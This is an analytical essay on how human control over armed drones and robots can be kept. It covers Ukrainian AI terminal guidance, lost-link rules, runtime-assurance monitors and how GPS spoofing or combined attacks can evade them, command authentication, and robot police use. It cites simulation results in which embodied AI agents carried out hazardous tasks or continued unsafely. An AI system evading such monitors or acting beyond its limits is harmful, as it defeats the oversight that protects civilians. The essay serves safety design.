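Someone who wants human approval for every strike could accept the first two rows, and perhaps the third, since a person approved that strike. A supporter of more autonomy would change the last row to let the drone search within the envelope.

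The third row is the hardest to get right. The duty to call off an attack that becomes unlawful continues after the link fails, when nobody can recall the drone. Aborting automatically when software detects a change can fulfill part of that duty, but the commander's limits have to cover changes the software can't detect.

The position check also needs a rule for spoofing. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so if it had a trustworthy position ten seconds ago, it can reject any signal that puts it 2 km from there. A careful spoofer can still get past this rule by making the false position drift slowly enough.

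### Terminal guidance in practice

Terminal guidance is an example of the third row. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, a widely used targeting system for FPV drones. It requires a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting functions. The pilot flies by video and watches the signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming pushes it towards zero, she can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. Once she has confirmed a target, she activates the lock and the software flies the final approach. She can still make small corrections while the link lasts.

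The operator has to lock the drone onto its target before jamming cuts the link. Ukrainian operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, a deputy minister told Janes. CSIS puts the radius of the portable jammers that protect Russian equipment at roughly 200 to 300 metres. If a drone locks on from 500 metres and dives at 100 km/h, its operator has about 7 seconds to call it off before it comes within 300 metres, and it then flies alone for about 11 seconds. The deputy minister said Russian tactical jammers have a longer range, about equal to the distance at which operators select targets. If he is right, the operator may lose contact as soon as the drone locks on, and it would then fly alone for 18 to 36 seconds.

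The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a strike of this kind near Borysivka, a village by the Russian border. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones sent to attack a Russian drone team in warehouses. For the third attempt, a pilot named Lipa used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. His navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed they had the right building. Lipa then locked on. The drone lost its signal during the descent and hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the impact, but it was unclear whether the strike had harmed anyone.

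The evidence for the better-known strike of November 2025 is thinner. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) interviewed a pilot with the call sign Mex for the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. He had recently hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away, and he said this would have been impossible without the guidance. Drones like his can continue after losing contact, but the report doesn't state outright that his did. Amy McAuliffe, writing in Salon, says the link was disrupted after a human had selected the target. Both accounts treat the target as probably a tank, so it may have been something else even though a person selected it.

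### How much guidance improves the hit rate

According to CSIS, guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. These figures come from Bondar's interviews rather than from measurements by CSIS. She writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, though the companies had a commercial interest in high numbers. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a Ukrainian official had given Reuters a similar forecast in July 2024, saying that AI-operated FPV drones could reach hit rates of around 80 percent.

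How much guidance improves the hit rate depends on who would otherwise be flying. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. A guided hit rate of 75 percent would be at least five times the typical rate, but less than twice the rate of a skilled pilot who hits 40 percent of the time. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both assessments can be right if guidance helps mainly on flights that jamming would have ended.

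A hit is also an imprecise measure. According to CSIS, operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the thin armour. More importantly, none of these figures measures how often a drone hit the wrong object.

RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde, says that the first ten launches with TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, all hit their targets. A module with a true hit rate of 75 percent would hit ten out of ten about one time in eighteen, so the result suggests that TFL-1 is good but doesn't show that it is nearly perfect.

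In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and its innovation cluster Brave1 tested modules from seven companies in the same scenario. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A team passed if it scored two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

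A module with a hit rate of p passes that test with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 50 percent for a module that hits half the time and 78 percent for one that hits 70 percent of the time. If all seven modules hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about one trial in 16. The modules are therefore probably better than that, but hit rates of 70 and 90 percent are both consistent with the results. The ministry mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic in its description, so the test gives little evidence of how the modules would perform against an opponent.

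The ministry also claimed that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number. A larger supply of drones could explain part of the rise. Deliveries of drones of all kinds rose almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Better record-keeping could also explain part of it. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) reports that monthly entries in the system where Ukrainian crews log their missions grew more than ninefold over the same nine months. The ministry has not said whether its count of AI-guided strikes comes from that system. The claim is good evidence that Ukraine uses AI guidance much more than it did in January, but weak evidence of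 how well the guidance works, because more strikes need not mean better accuracy.

### How permission goes stale

The operator gives permission based on what she last saw, but the target may stop being valid after that, for example because friendly troops have captured it. If a target stops being valid at a constant rate r per minute, the probability that it is still valid after t minutes is e^(−rt). At 2 percent a minute, that probability is 98 percent after one minute and 55 percent after thirty.

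Nobody has measured these rates, and they must differ greatly between targets. The ones below are illustrative:

| Target | Rate per minute | Valid after 1 minute | Valid after 30 minutes | Time until validity falls to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar mast fixed to a hilltop | 0.1% | 99.9% | 97% | 51 minutes |
| Radar vehicle | 2% | 98% | 55% | 2.6 minutes |
| Soldier who may surrender or be wounded | 20% | 82% | 0.2% | 15 seconds |

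A commander could use the last column to set an expiry time for each kind of target. The clock has to start from the last picture the operator could properly see, because a degraded link may have been showing her old images for some time before it failed. If the link returns briefly, the clock should restart only if she looks at the target again and confirms it.

An opponent can exploit the assumption that targets become invalid at a constant rate. If he knows that a locked drone will continue for ten minutes, he can jam it early and use the time to swap the radar vehicle for something else. A shorter expiry time prevents this, but more drones will run out of time and abort, so he can stop more attacks by jamming. At a rate of 2 percent per minute, a target has about a 0.4 percent chance of becoming invalid during the 11 seconds of a typical final dive, so a short lock largely avoids the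 problem.

### Why a lock and a search are different delegations

In a lock, the operator has already chosen the object and the software steers to keep following it, whereas in a search the software has to choose the object itself. It therefore makes a new judgement about everything the camera passes.

Suppose a drone searches along a road for half an hour, passes ten civilian vehicles a minute, and wrongly flags 2 percent of them as military. It will wrongly flag about six of the 300 vehicles, with a roughly 64 percent chance that the first error comes within five minutes. The formula for stale permission doesn't capture this risk, because the operator approved a description rather than a particular vehicle. The description can still be up to date when the software applies it to the wrong truck.

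As Hindustan Times points out, a drone that follows a designated target and one that chooses its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. An observer on the ground can't tell them apart, and a software update can turn one into the other.

Some systems already fall in between. Mex told Reuters that his guidance software had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he set his mark 2 to 3 km from a car during the approach, he said, the software would adjust to it. This helps when the target is barely visible on a poor screen, but if two cars are close together, the software may be choosing between them. A rule could limit how far the software may move the operator's mark, because a 5-metre correction helps with aiming but a 500-metre correction is a small area search.

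Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike. Someone who launches an area search could also claim to have made that decision, even without having seen the target, so the ministry's statement doesn't establish which kind of delegation a crew is using.

Letting a drone search for its own target isn't always reckless. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing their signal. A bomber on a military airfield has a distinctive shape and few civilian objects around it, so a detector makes fewer dangerous mistakes there than on a public road. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks an operator could guide a drone to the target's area before it begins to search. He is much more worried about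 sending it 200 km by itself, because an error on the way could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

### Other rules for a lost link

The simplest alternative is for the drone to abort whenever the link fails. Engineers can verify this rule fairly easily, and no drone will attack on outdated permission. Under this rule, the Russian jammers at Borysivka would have stopped the third attack as well as the first two.

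Loitering, which means circling while trying to reconnect, delays the mission so that the operator can still make the decisions. It works best against a small jammer, since a drone that backs a few hundred metres away may recover its link. Against the 10-watt jammer in the earlier example, the drone would have to fly back to within 1.3 km of its operator, and would lose contact again on its next approach. Circling also drains the battery and alerts people below. Loitering therefore suits a large reconnaissance drone with hours of fuel much better than an FPV drone with a few minutes of battery left.

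A third approach adjusts authority continuously according to how far the drone can trust its information. Oktenli (2026) proposes such a design, HMAA-UAV, in *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments*, a self-deposited paper that has not been peer reviewed. The software estimates how trustworthy each sensor is and combines the estimates using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that allows for "don't know" as well as for and against. The combined estimate sets the drone's authority at one of four levels, and a severe loss of trust triggers a fixed recovery routine.

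A companion report, *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), gives more of the mathematics for a five-level version. It calculates authority as a number between 0 and 1 from the operator's quality, confidence in the context, the threat in the environment, and sensor trust. Sensor trust multiplies the rest of the formula, so a skilled operator can't make up for unreliable sensors. If the other factors together come to 0.9, a fall in sensor trust from 1 to 0.2 cuts authority from 0.9 to 0.18. The report also uses hysteresis, meaning the drone enters and leaves its warning state at different thresholds. This keeps authority from repeatedly rising and falling when jamming comes in bursts.

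Oktenli tested HMAA-UAV in 250 runs of a browser simulation, across five scenarios that included satellite spoofing and loss of radio contact. The simulated drone detected a collapse of trust in under 200 milliseconds and changed its authority level in about 150 milliseconds. These times come from a simulated clock, so they don't show how fast real hardware would respond, and the companion report lists formal proof and hardware tests as future work. The idea is still appealing because authority falls as conditions get worse. Its main weakness is that good spoofing can leave the sensors in agreement and trust high. An opponent could also stop an attack by jamming the drone to lower its authority.

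Other researchers account for the drawbacks of a handover. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews strategies that weigh decision quality against delay and coordination effort. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) turns a similar idea into a formal rule. While the machine is in control, it hands over only if the expected advantage of human control exceeds a threshold divided by the human's propensity to override the machine. If jamming makes an override impossible, that propensity is effectively zero and the required advantage becomes infinite, so the machine would keep control however badly it was doing. The rule makes sense for a team that stays in contact, but a jammed drone needs limits that don't depend on a person stepping in.

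Hepworth and colleagues, who favour command by intent, find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy requirements for human control. Terminal guidance partly answers this objection, because its main benefit is steering through jamming, which it can still do when barred from choosing new targets. The paradox is more serious for a drone whose purpose is to find moving trucks far beyond radio range.

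### Whether hybrids combine both sets of failures

A hybrid drone might inherit the weaknesses of both remote control and autonomy, because an opponent can jam its link and fool its software. Its parts can also fail in combination even when each works properly alone, a problem that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls non-compositionality. For example, tracking software may assume that the target moves smoothly from one image to the next. That assumption can fail if the cruise control carries the drone through 20 seconds of jamming and the scene changes in the meantime.

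Simple arithmetic shows how far the objection goes. Suppose the operator marks the wrong object 5 percent of the time, and the tracker slips to another object on 3 percent of locked approaches. A locked attack then goes wrong about 8 percent of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.97). In 100 attacks where the link fails during 60 final approaches, and ignoring drones that simply miss, three rules give these results:

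| Rule | Right target | Wrong target | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator flies; drone aborts if the link fails | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| Operator flies; lock takes over if the link fails | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Software searches alone among 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, with the detector described earlier | 32 | 68 | 0 |

The hybrid makes more wrong strikes than the operator who aborts, both in total and per successful strike. But it completes more than twice as many attacks, and whether that justifies five more wrong strikes depends on the target and who is nearby. Compared with software that searches a crowded district, the hybrid is far better on both counts. An advocate of the technical claim therefore has to argue that aborting is an unacceptable failure, which is reasonable when the target is an artillery battery shelling a town and less so when it is a truck that will pass again tomorrow.

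The figures also suggest that the operator should keep flying while the link works, because the tracker would only add errors. The system should prepare the lock in the background and use it when the link fails.

### Whether handovers confuse responsibility

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that if shared control is ambiguous, each party may expect the other to act. Handing control to the machine is relatively clear in terminal guidance, when the drone steers itself through the final approach to a target. New York Times journalists watched a test of Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot selected the lock, a red banner read "ENGAGE", and he lifted his hands from the controller. Just before impact he took control back, and the drone banked away from the test vehicle. The test took place in daylight, with a clear view and only one vehicle.

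Taking control back after a lost link is harder. According to the survey, the operator should receive information at handover about the current state, the hazard, the task, the system's limitations, the actions available and the time left. If she needs eight seconds to absorb this, a drone at 100 km/h flies another 220 metres. If the link returns 150 metres from the target, she has nominal control but no real chance to use it. The drone could break off and climb when contact returns, unless it is too close to do so safely. Alternatively, the software could stay in charge until she explicitly accepts control, so that she isn't blamed for what happens while she is still reading the screen.

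The survey recommends recording who or what had control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took over. An attack drone usually destroys its own record, so the ground station has to save the designation and the envelope before the link fails. Ukrainian crews entered more than 1.8 million completed missions in September 2026 alone, so an army can keep records on a large scale. But those entries describe results, so an investigator couldn't use them to determine who was in control in the last ten seconds.

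Encryption also makes strikes harder to investigate. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software so that Russia can't copy it. The investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike were able to make their findings because the module was not encrypted. An army could protect its software and still allow investigations by keeping a sealed copy of each software version and mission file for its own investigators, though outsiders would then have to trust the army.

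### Whether envelopes widen under pressure

This objection has the strongest evidence of the three. Early Underdog modules could guide a drone over its last 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 the range had grown to 2,000 metres. At 100 km/h, a drone may now fly alone for 72 seconds, up from 14. Each increase helped crews attack from further away without requiring anyone to announce a change in the human role.

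Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. It describes Ukrainian drones that autonomously hunt for Russian supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. The Fourth Law told CSIS that terminal guidance was the first of five steps towards full autonomy. The plan combines automatic targeting with automatic bomb release, so the pilot would only launch the drone and assign a point on the map.

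UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian soldiers who fly drones with the TFL-1 module earn extra "e-points", each worth about $242 in equipment. The reward encourages crews to adopt a useful tool, but it also gives them a reason to use automation when the link is good and their commander wants them to keep flying by hand.

McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting decisions. She notes that Russian officials describe human control mainly as the ability to change a system, switch it off or limit its targets, without stressing that a person must verify each target. A very large envelope could satisfy that description. Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA Dynamics, told The New York Times that he was unsure where the technology would lead.

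Armies may still be able to keep to a limit. A longer lock is a modest change if a person still picks the target, and Ukraine has kept human selection as its stated rule through years of severe pressure. But limits offer little protection if the unit bound by them can loosen them whenever it needs more hits. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* similarly argues that greater autonomy in software should not replace respect for the limits a user has chosen.

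An army could treat every increase in range, running time or target types as a new permission. Someone outside the unit would have to approve it after tests against a team trying to fool the drone, and a separate onboard monitor would have to enforce its limits. A unit under attack will find this slow, so commanders could approve wider limits for emergencies in advance to avoid improvising. Unless someone renewed them, the wider limits would expire on a set date and the drone's software would return to the old ones.

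## Safeguards that enforce limits during a mission

An onboard monitor can keep a drone within its mission limits even if nobody can fully verify the rest of its software. The monitor checks the drone's position, speed and next command, and replaces any command that would break a limit. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The monitor has to be simple enough to verify separately, and it has to act before the drone breaks a limit.

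### A simple controller behind a complex one

In a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the computer scientist Lui Sha described his Simplex design, which has four parts. A complex controller does the normal work. A simple backup controller performs a few safe actions, such as stopping or circling. A monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the machine within its limits after the complex controller's next command. If so, a switching rule passes the command on; otherwise, it gives control to the backup.

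In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow, but engineers have proved that it works. The other is fast but too complex to verify. The computer runs the fast one and then checks the order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the order is wrong or the program takes too long, the computer sorts the list with the slow one.

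Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated new control software flies the aircraft but should stay within conditions that a second controller, based on the older 747's, could also handle. The complex part can also be a person. A hospital pump that lets patients request painkillers has to stay safe whatever the patient does, and a monitor can similarly keep a drone's operator within the envelope.

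In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again whenever the complex controller changes. This is an advantage for drones, whose makers may update target recognition between missions. But they warn that a monitor adds cost, more parts that can fail and more places to attack. They advise against using one if a simple controller could do the whole job.

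### When a drone has to start stopping

A monitor has to act before the machine reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine in a smaller region, the safe set, from which the backup can still prevent a breach.

Suppose a commander sets a geofence, a boundary on the map that a drone may not cross, and a drone that can hover is flying straight at it at 30 m/s. The drone can brake at 5 m/s², takes 0.5 seconds to react, and has a position error of up to 50 m. Its braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a, which is 90 m here, and it covers another 15 m while it reacts. Allowing for the position error, it must begin to stop 90 + 15 + 50 = 155 m from the boundary.

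| Speed | Braking | Reaction | Position error | Must begin to stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m | 50 m | 65 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 10 m | 50 m | 100 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 15 m | 50 m | 155 m |
| 40 m/s | 160 m | 20 m | 50 m | 230 m |

A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its backup could be to fly in a circle. At 30 m/s, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the circle has a radius of 180 m. The drone then has to begin its turn 245 m from the boundary.

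Full braking at exactly 155 m would be abrupt, and a drone near that line might switch repeatedly between its two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a smoother method based on a quantity h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the hovering drone, h can be the spare distance, meaning its distance from the boundary minus the distance in the table's last column. The monitor accepts only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

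dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast the spare distance may shrink, and the limit is proportional to the distance left. If α is 0.5 per second, a drone with 100 m to spare may lose at most 50 m per second, and one with 10 m to spare may lose at most 5 m per second. When the spare distance reaches zero, it may not shrink further, so a drone that starts inside the safe set stays there. If the controller's command would violate the condition, the monitor substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

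α determines how early the monitor acts. A drone cruising at 30 m/s loses 30 m of spare distance per second. With α at 0.5, it has to start slowing when it has 60 m to spare, which is 215 m from the boundary. With α at 2, it can hold its speed until it is 170 m from the boundary, but then has to slow down much more sharply.

The guarantee also depends on the numbers used to calculate h. If a heavier payload reduced the drone's braking deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the drone would need another 22.5 m to stop from 30 m/s.

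### A correct monitor with a false position

Suppose an opponent spoofs the satellite signal so that the drone's calculated position is 400 m further inside the boundary than its true position. When the monitor calculates that 155 m remain and orders a stop, the drone is already 245 m outside. It travels another 105 m while it reacts and brakes, stopping 350 m beyond the boundary. The monitor fails to detect this serious violation and records that the drone stopped 50 m inside.

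Hobbs and colleagues show how to extend the barrier condition to errors and disturbances that stay within a stated bound. The 50 m allowance is such a bound. It may fairly describe the error of an ordinary receiver, but an opponent could cause a larger error.

A second, independent position source can expose a spoofed satellite position. Suppose the satellite position is normally within 50 m of the truth, and a position found by matching camera images to a map is within 100 m. Without spoofing, the two can't differ by more than 150 m, so a monitor can flag any larger difference. A satellite error of 400 m would make them differ by at least 300 m, which the monitor would detect. But an error of up to 250 m could escape detection if the camera position was 100 m wrong in the same direction.

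To allow for that, the drone would have to start braking 355 m from the edge of the envelope instead of 155 m. In a mission envelope 3 km square, the area where it can fly at full speed in any direction would shrink from about 80 percent of the total to 58 percent. An opponent could also use the safeguard to prevent the attack, by spoofing the position the other way so that the drone seems to be leaving the envelope and the monitor stops it.

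The backup also has to be safe wherever the drone is. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from a research institute in Abu Dhabi that develops such systems, describes a light show in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 of 500 drones attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost. An armed drone that can't reliably determine its position should first disable its weapon, because it can do that safely without a map, while choosing a place to land is harder.

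### The F-16 that pulled itself up

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

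Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as an example of runtime assurance in which the complex controller is a person. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery at that moment, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the path, plus a safety buffer, would hit the ground.

JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch credited the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. She gave this count, the latest, when Lockheed Martin announced a contract to equip Israeli F-16s with the system, which NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research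 Laboratory (AFRL), gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The counts come from the system's maker and its main user, and some of those pilots might have recovered without it, as a Taiwanese pilot did in December 2025. He passed out in an F-16 that lacked the system and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, then came round after repeated calls from his wingman and flew home, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Even so, the F-16 record is the best field evidence that an independent safeguard can make a person and a machine together more dependable than the person alone.

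The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from different angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery. They had good reason to avoid intervening too early, since one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

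F-16 pilots can switch off their automatic ground collision avoidance system, and that freedom helped them trust it. But that system mainly protects the pilot, while an armed drone's monitor mainly protects people on the ground, so only someone outside the unit operating the drone should be able to switch the monitor off or widen the limits it enforces.

### Why terrain is easier to avoid than civilians

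The ground doesn't move, so surveyors can map it in advance. Unlike an enemy, it can't try to deceive the aircraft. Everyone agrees on what counts as hitting it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Engineers can therefore express "don't hit the ground" as a distance, calculate it many times a second, and test the result by diving aircraft toward real hills.

They have no such measure for "don't attack civilians". People move, so a map can't show where they are, and whether an attack on or near them is lawful depends on the circumstances. A monitor would need a formula for h that reaches zero when an attack becomes unlawful, and nobody can write one. Even for ordinary aerospace systems, Hobbs and colleagues cite the view that specifying what a system should do is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying it.

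Checking that a vehicle is military is about as hard as recognising it in the first place, unlike in Sha's sorting example, where a computer can check that a list is sorted far more easily than it can sort one. If the monitor uses the same detector as the targeting software, it will approve the detector's mistakes. A separate heat sensor might reveal people whom the camera missed, but it would not show whether they are soldiers, prisoners or farmers.

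Engineers can still enforce simpler rules that protect some civilians. For example, a monitor could block every attack within 300 m of a listed hospital or school. The geofence method can enforce this rule because it is based on distance, but the rule protects only sites that are listed correctly. A monitor that relied on the outdated database at Minab would have allowed the attack on the school.

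### Protecting orders, software and records

An opponent who can't get past the monitor may try to change its instructions. Authenticated commands make this harder. The ground station and the drone share a secret key, and the station uses it to calculate a short code from each message. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Each message also includes a number that the drone accepts only once, so an opponent can't record a genuine "attack" order and send it again later.

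Encryption hides a message but doesn't necessarily prove who sent it, so drones also need authentication. Orders to abort need it as much as orders to attack, because otherwise anyone with a transmitter could send the whole force home. Authentication doesn't protect against jamming, which stops messages from arriving, and it fails if the enemy captures a working ground station. Giving each drone its own key at least prevents the enemy from using a key taken from one wreck against the others.

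The maker signs each version of the drone's software with a private key, and the drone checks the signature with the matching public key before it starts. This would stop someone from altering the detector in a warehouse, but the maker could still sign a detector that an attacker had already corrupted during training. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the drone has to refuse versions older than the one it has. Commanders could sign mission envelopes in the same way, so that a crew couldn't quietly extend the limits set for it.

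The monitor should also run on separate hardware. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and proposes putting that part on its own chip so that a failure of the main operating system can't affect it. On an armed drone, the weapon's firing circuit could run through that chip, so that the main computer could request an attack but not carry one out by itself.

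Running a safeguard on separate hardware doesn't help if it depends on the same data as the system it checks. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in 2026, a former instructor told NOWnews that people shouldn't simply blame its lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it can't act if that computer has failed. To limit the danger of bad data, the F-16 uses other monitors to look for failures in the systems that support Auto GCAS, according to Hobbs and colleagues. If the monitors find a failure, Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery. Without this check, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

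Tamper-resistant logs help investigators establish which limits were in force during a mission. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An insider could still rewrite the entire chain or delete its end, so the ground station should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an office outside the unit. These measures can prove that nobody altered an entry, but not that the entry was true. If someone spoofed a drone's navigation signal, its log could show that it had stayed inside the boundary when it had actually left.

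### Rules for robots that make their own plans

Simplex works well for physical limits such as speed and distance. Researchers have recently tried to extend the idea to embodied agents, which are AI systems that plan tasks and carry them out with a robot. These agents need supervision. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which even the most cautious system refused only 10 percent of hazardous tasks.

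Qin and colleagues move the rules out of the agent into a separate governance layer. Before each action, the layer checks whether the agent may use that ability and whether the rules for that place allow it. During the action, the layer monitors for problems and can interrupt the robot, return it to an earlier state or let a person take over. The same robot can have stricter rules near people than in an empty laboratory, without any change to the agent.

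In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the layer blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely fell from 100 percent to 22.2 percent. The robot recovered within the rules in 90.7 percent of trials. Other methods that check rules before an action did that equally well, but only the new layer detected violations during the action, catching 61.3 percent of them. This supports checking a drone's permission throughout its flight instead of once at launch.

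All of these results come from simulation, and field tests on physical robots are still missing. The error rates are far too high for a weapon. If each forbidden action has an independent 3.8 percent chance of getting through, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 18 attempts. Qin and colleagues claim to prove that every action must pass through the layer, which is valuable, but the layer can still approve the wrong action.

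### Testing against an active opponent

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. The Pentagon's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2018) describes a similar approach in stages. Testers first identify where an opponent could get into the system. They then look for weaknesses with the developers' help, and later play the opponent while a military unit tries to carry out its mission using the system.

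The team attacking a drone with a geofence should get a captured drone to take apart, because a real opponent will have one. The team could shift the drone's satellite position a few metres at a time, replay old commands, install older software or cut power to the monitor. It should also combine attacks, for example by spoofing the position while smoke blinds the camera that would have revealed the false position.

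Testers should count both breaches of the limits and missions that the safeguard stopped needlessly. Even one breach in 300 attempts is serious, because an opponent would repeat it. If the team never causes a breach, the rule of three applies only to the kinds of attack it tried. The developers should fix what the team found and then let it try again, because a fix can create a new weakness.

### Which limits a machine can enforce

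| Limit | What the monitor depends on | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An onboard clock | How long permission should last |
| Number of attacks | A counter in the firing circuit | How many attacks are justified |
| Area | A true position | Whether the area is suitable and the map up to date |
| Only the marked target | A tracker that hasn't slipped to another object | Whether the target is lawful |
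| Type of target | A detector that decoys don't fool | What this particular object is being used for |
| No excessive harm to civilians | No adequate measure exists | How many people are at risk, and whether the military gain justifies it |
| No attack on people who surrender | No reliable measure exists | What a person's gestures mean |

A time limit is the easiest to enforce in a contested environment. A cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by 0.024 seconds after 20 minutes, and it needs no outside signal that an opponent could spoof. A counter in the firing circuit that limits the number of attacks is almost as dependable. Short missions and a limit of one attack therefore offer protection even when the drone's position estimate and detector are both wrong.

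An area limit is worth enforcing too, but its strength depends on how well the drone can detect spoofing. A limit on target type is only as reliable as the detector that identifies the target. For the last two rows, a monitor can hold fire when it detects a warning sign, such as a person beside the vehicle, but the absence of warning signs doesn't establish that an attack is lawful.

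## Police, border and infrastructure robots

Outside armed conflict, international human rights law allows force only in response to what a person is doing. A police officer may therefore not shoot a sleeping murderer, although a soldier in war may attack a sleeping enemy soldier. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a submission to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, summarises the conditions: force must be absolutely necessary, a last resort and proportionate, and the state must take precautions and answer for the result. Under UN principles from 1990, police may intentionally kill with firearms only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

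A target profile can describe a tank or a uniform, but not whether force is necessary. For police, that depends on whether a person is about to hurt someone and whether anything milder, such as talking, would stop them. The ICRC therefore warns that if armies develop autonomous weapons that target people, police and other security forces may end up using them too, which would probably be incompatible with human rights law. This is a prediction, but a US federal programme has passed surplus military equipment to police for decades.

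Police also usually work around bystanders. In a crowd with one gunman, most of the people that even a good detector flagged would be harmless, just as most of the vehicles it flagged in a busy district would be civilian. But police can usually stop, retreat or wait, which an army under attack often can't.

### The Dallas bomb and San Francisco's policy

On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, shot dead five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. When hours of negotiation failed, police put about a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a wall near him and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was probably the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

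Officers chose the plan, steered the robot and set off the charge, so the killing would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every use of force. The dispute is about whether the killing was necessary. Police often justify shooting someone by the danger to themselves, and a robot removes much of that danger. Critics asked why the police couldn't have kept waiting. The police chief, David Brown, said the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone. Waiting had risks, since Johnson was still armed and claimed to have planted bombs, but a robot can make waiting safer by watching a suspect or carrying a phone to him.

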